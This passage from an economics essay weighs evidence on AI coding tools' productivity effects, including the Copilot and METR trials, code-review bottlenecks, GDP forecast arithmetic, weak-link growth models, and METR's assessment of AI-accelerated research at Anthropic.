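The estimate of σ is fragile. Demirer and colleagues chose the values of θ and σ that best reproduced the autocomplete results, assuming that both are the same at every stage, and they call the exercise suggestive. The low value of σ depends heavily on one steep drop, from 228% more lines of code to 51% more files changed. If Copilot leads people to accept longer code than they would have typed, some of that drop reflects wordier code rather than a shortage of human effort. Demirer and colleagues reply that developers approve every autocomplete suggestion, but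 they may still approve code that is longer than necessary.

The model also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but a developer who finishes coding sooner can spend the time reviewing other people's work, which would turn more of the coding gain into shipped software.

### Code review as the bottleneck

Better evidence for the mechanism comes from inside companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used coding, task-tracking and calendar records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They argue that much of the difference in timing comes from how long security checks and legal approval take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

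Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These effects are smaller than those in the GitHub data, partly because they average over everyone at a firm, including people who rarely use the tools. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks that firms marked as resolved, which happens once the code is in use, and the whole features or projects completed. Neither measure rose by a statistically significant amount. A modest increase is still possible, but for agents the data rule out one of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a gain.

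After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. So reviewers had more code to read, and the code needed more work. Experienced developers in METR's first trial similarly lost time checking and correcting what the AI wrote.

A bottleneck in human review matters less if AI can do the reviewing. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company that did not limit spending on AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, its active developers were opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 46% to the developers' own use of AI, and the rest to company-wide trends. They consider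 the exact figure uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with written comments from a person also fell, from 39% to 21%. Even so, most changes still got merged, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise.

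That is encouraging, but the result comes from one company in unusually favourable conditions, and counting reversals can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The gain was also concentrated in newer code. Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. METR's first trial took place in older projects.

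In Demirer and colleagues' data, too, the bottleneck seems to move as AI takes over later stages. Autonomous agents raised commits by 34% and pull requests by 72%. These agents open pull requests themselves, so the gain in pull requests didn't have to pass through a person first. Companies can also move people to where the work piles up. In an MIT Sloan article by Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends smaller teams, with more resources for merging, releasing and maintaining software.

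It is unclear how far either remedy can go. He and colleagues found that the added pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so developers had not simply split up their work to meet the target. But the researchers had no measure of what the extra code accomplished.

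## What the results imply for forecasts of faster economic growth

Growth forecasts depend on what the extra code is worth. Nobody has measured that directly, so forecasters have started from programmers' speed and extrapolated.

In the paper on their trial, Peng and colleagues wrote that a 55.8% productivity increase across computer and mathematical occupations would save the US economy a significant amount and have a notable impact on GDP growth, but they did not say how large the impact would be. These occupations, which include programmers, data scientists and statisticians, employed 4.6 million people in the United States in 2021. Those workers earned $464.8 billion, roughly 2% of GDP. Saving 55.8% of their wages would free about $259 billion, or 1.1% of GDP.

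GitHub soon published a much bigger number. Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023), in *Sea Change in Software Development*, projected that AI coding tools could add over $1.5 trillion to world GDP by 2030. Thomas Dohmke was GitHub's chief executive at the time. The projection has four steps:

1. Copilot's users accepted about 30% of its suggestions, according to data on 934,533 people. The authors treat this as a 30% gain in productivity.
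2. They expect the world to have 45 million developers in 2030, up from 27 million in 2023.
3. A 30% gain would then be like adding 15 million developers.
4. Each added developer would be worth nearly $100,000 a year. This comes from an estimate by the consultancy Korn Ferry that a shortage of 85.2 million skilled workers would cost the world $8.4 trillion.

Thirty per cent of 45 million is 13.5 million, and without the rounding the total falls to about $1.3 trillion. The first step is a more serious problem, because an acceptance rate measures the share of suggestions that programmers keep, not the time they save. In METR's 2025 trial, developers accepted more than 30% of their tool's suggestions and still worked more slowly with it. Dohmke and colleagues point to surveys in which developers who accept more suggestions also report higher productivity. Even if those reports are accurate,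 they don't show that accepting 30% of suggestions raises productivity by 30%.

### From speed to GDP

A standard approximation makes it easier to compare the studies:

gain in output = share of the economy × ln(speed multiple)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the share is the part of GDP that goes to the workers who speed up. The formula has diminishing returns, because each doubling of programmers' speed adds the same percentage to output, about 1.4% if their share is 2%.

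| Evidence | Speed multiple | Change in US output | Range, from the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot trial, 2022 | 2.26 | +1.6% | +0.5% to +4.4% |
| Field experiments, 2022–23 | 1.26 | +0.5% | +0.1% to +0.8% |
| METR trial, 2025 | 0.84 | −0.35% | −0.7% to −0.04% |

These are one-off changes in the level of output. If programmers took five years to adopt the tools, Peng's result would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for those five years and nothing afterwards. Growth would stay higher only if programmers kept getting faster.

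The estimate varies more than threefold depending on the study used, and can even be negative. But none of these figures is close to an economic take-off. Even if programmers worked 100 times as fast, the formula would give a one-off gain of only about 9%.

The formula assumes that wages measure what programmers' work is worth and that everyone in the 2% speeds up on everything they do. The second assumption probably makes the results too high, because many of these people write little code.

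The 1.6% estimate is also based on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between software and everything else, which means extra software can stand in for other inputs fairly well. If the elasticity were 0.5, Peng's speed-up would add 1.1%, and unlimited programming speed would add only 2%.

But the formula also understates growth in one way, because it leaves out whatever better software allows people in other fields to invent, including better AI. Most of the disagreement about growth is over how much those inventions would add.

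### Why speed overstates value

When AI makes some tasks faster, people do more of them, including some that weren't worth doing before. METR therefore distinguishes three measures of what AI adds: the time it saves on the tasks people did before they had AI, the time it saves on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work.

METR gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

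- The old tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- The new tasks would have taken twelve hours without AI and now take eight, a gain of 50%.
- The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

Half of this engineer's work doubles in speed, so the share-times-logarithm formula gives 0.5 × ln(2), or about 35%. The exact figure is 41%, because the formula is an approximation that works well only for small gains, such as those in the table above. The three measures differ more as AI gets better at one kind of task. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67% on old tasks, 200% on new ones and 124% in value.

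This ranking holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. METR's own 2025 trial shows that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps, and then the value gain could fall outside the two limits.

The distinction matters for forecasts based on what people do with a chatbot. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimate that Anthropic's Claude raises overall productivity by roughly 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time needed by 80%, a fivefold speedup. Multiplying 0.11 by ln(5) gives their estimate. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, because the fivefold speedup applies to the particular requests people bring to Claude. Someone may translate a paragraph five times as fast with Claude without doing all their translation work five times as fast.

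METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 to try to measure AI's effect on both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions. On one of these questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

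If the whole 2% of the economy gained as much as these respondents report, the formula would give 2.2% of GDP using their reported speed gains and between 0.7% and 1.4% using their reported gains in value. Even the value figures are probably too high. Developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their gains, and METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey. METR also examined the seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two value questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample also isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

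### The case for modest growth

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports his 2025 estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. He lowered this to less than 0.53% because some tasks are hard for AI to learn, as they depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success.

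That ceiling covers the whole economy, yet it looks low beside the figures for programmers. If the field experiments' 26% gain spread to the full 2%, programming alone would account for most of the ceiling, and those experiments tested only early autocomplete. Other economists have also disputed Acemoglu's inputs, including Aghion and Bunel, who changed some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

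A more general argument for expecting slow growth is that the tasks AI doesn't speed up limit output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links". Their model applies the idea behind the pass-through formula to the whole economy. Even if every task but one could be done in unlimited amounts, the remaining task would limit output.

Jones and Tonetti support it with a historical estimate. They find that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but existing machines had kept improving, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. On this account, speeding up an already automated task adds little, and growth comes mainly from automating new tasks. For AI and programming, the range of jobs an agent can take over would then matter more than how fast it writes code.

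Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If automation spreads through the whole economy as fast as it has in the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These numbers are less solid than the argument. Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary, and they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks were automated in which year, a step they call heroic.

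In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects weak links to delay it. For example, he notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute.

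The disagreement with those who expect explosive growth is therefore largely about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti because growth in their fastest scenario reaches "only" 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects automation to come sooner and so to raise growth to at least 30%. Either rate would be extraordinary for a country that has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. We can't tell from trials of programmers which is right, because that depends on how soon machines can do the remaining tasks.

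### The case for acceleration

The early trials tested tools that are now obsolete, as people who expect faster growth point out, and METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Better tools increase the speedup, but even an enormous speedup adds little to growth as long as the gain stays within 2% of the economy.

The forecasters' stronger argument is that some programmers work on AI itself. Researchers at AI companies earn a tiny share of national income, but if AI helps them build better AI, the improved AI can take over tasks throughout the economy. A calculation based on programmers' share of wages doesn't include this effect.

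The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear answers, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

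Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

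METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, rather than at twice that pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR saw the redacted material, which could make a stronger case than the public evidence does. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important figure here, the share due to AI.

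The "twice as fast" in this assessment and the similar figure of 2.26 in Peng's trial measure different things. Peng timed people on one task, whereas METR compared a whole company's rate of progress with its past rate. That progress also depends on computing power and on how hard the next improvement is to find.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to convert one quantity into the other. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation runs as follows:

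1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on the quality of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Allowing for the uncertainty in METR's estimate, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast.
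3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Keeping up the pace therefore takes more and more help from AI, perhaps a tenfold speed-up by now.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weak support because self-reports have been far off before. Different weights for labour and computing power would also change the answer a great deal. The more secure conclusion is that a given speed-up among researchers should produce a smaller speed-up in AI progress, just as faster coding produces a smaller gain in shipped software.

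The acceleration might also compound. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation, in which each gain speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when that kind of compounding lasts. AI has to become capable of doing more research tasks, and it also has to use less computing power, so that the same computers can support more automated researchers. If capability improves too slowly, the tasks that only people can do limit the whole process, and if efficiency improves too slowly, there are too few automated researchers to sustain it.

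*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

All this makes the case for acceleration much stronger than any trial of programmers could. But it concerns progress in AI, and faster economic growth also requires companies to use the better AI, including for work in which success is hard to score. METR has the least evidence about that kind of work.

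### Productivity data so far

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper with data mostly up to June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had only a small effect on overall US productivity growth so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute this mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The researchers think large and lasting effects are likely in the future.

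Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, reached a similar view in November. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending and don't show that anyone has become more productive. Furman believes that AI is also starting to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the simulation.

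A gain of the size the field experiments imply would be hard to see in such data. Spread over three years, 0.5% of GDP comes to less than 0.2 percentage points a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. The figures Furman describes are therefore compatible with either a modest gain from faster programming or no gain at all, but they are evidence against AI having already produced a large gain across the economy.
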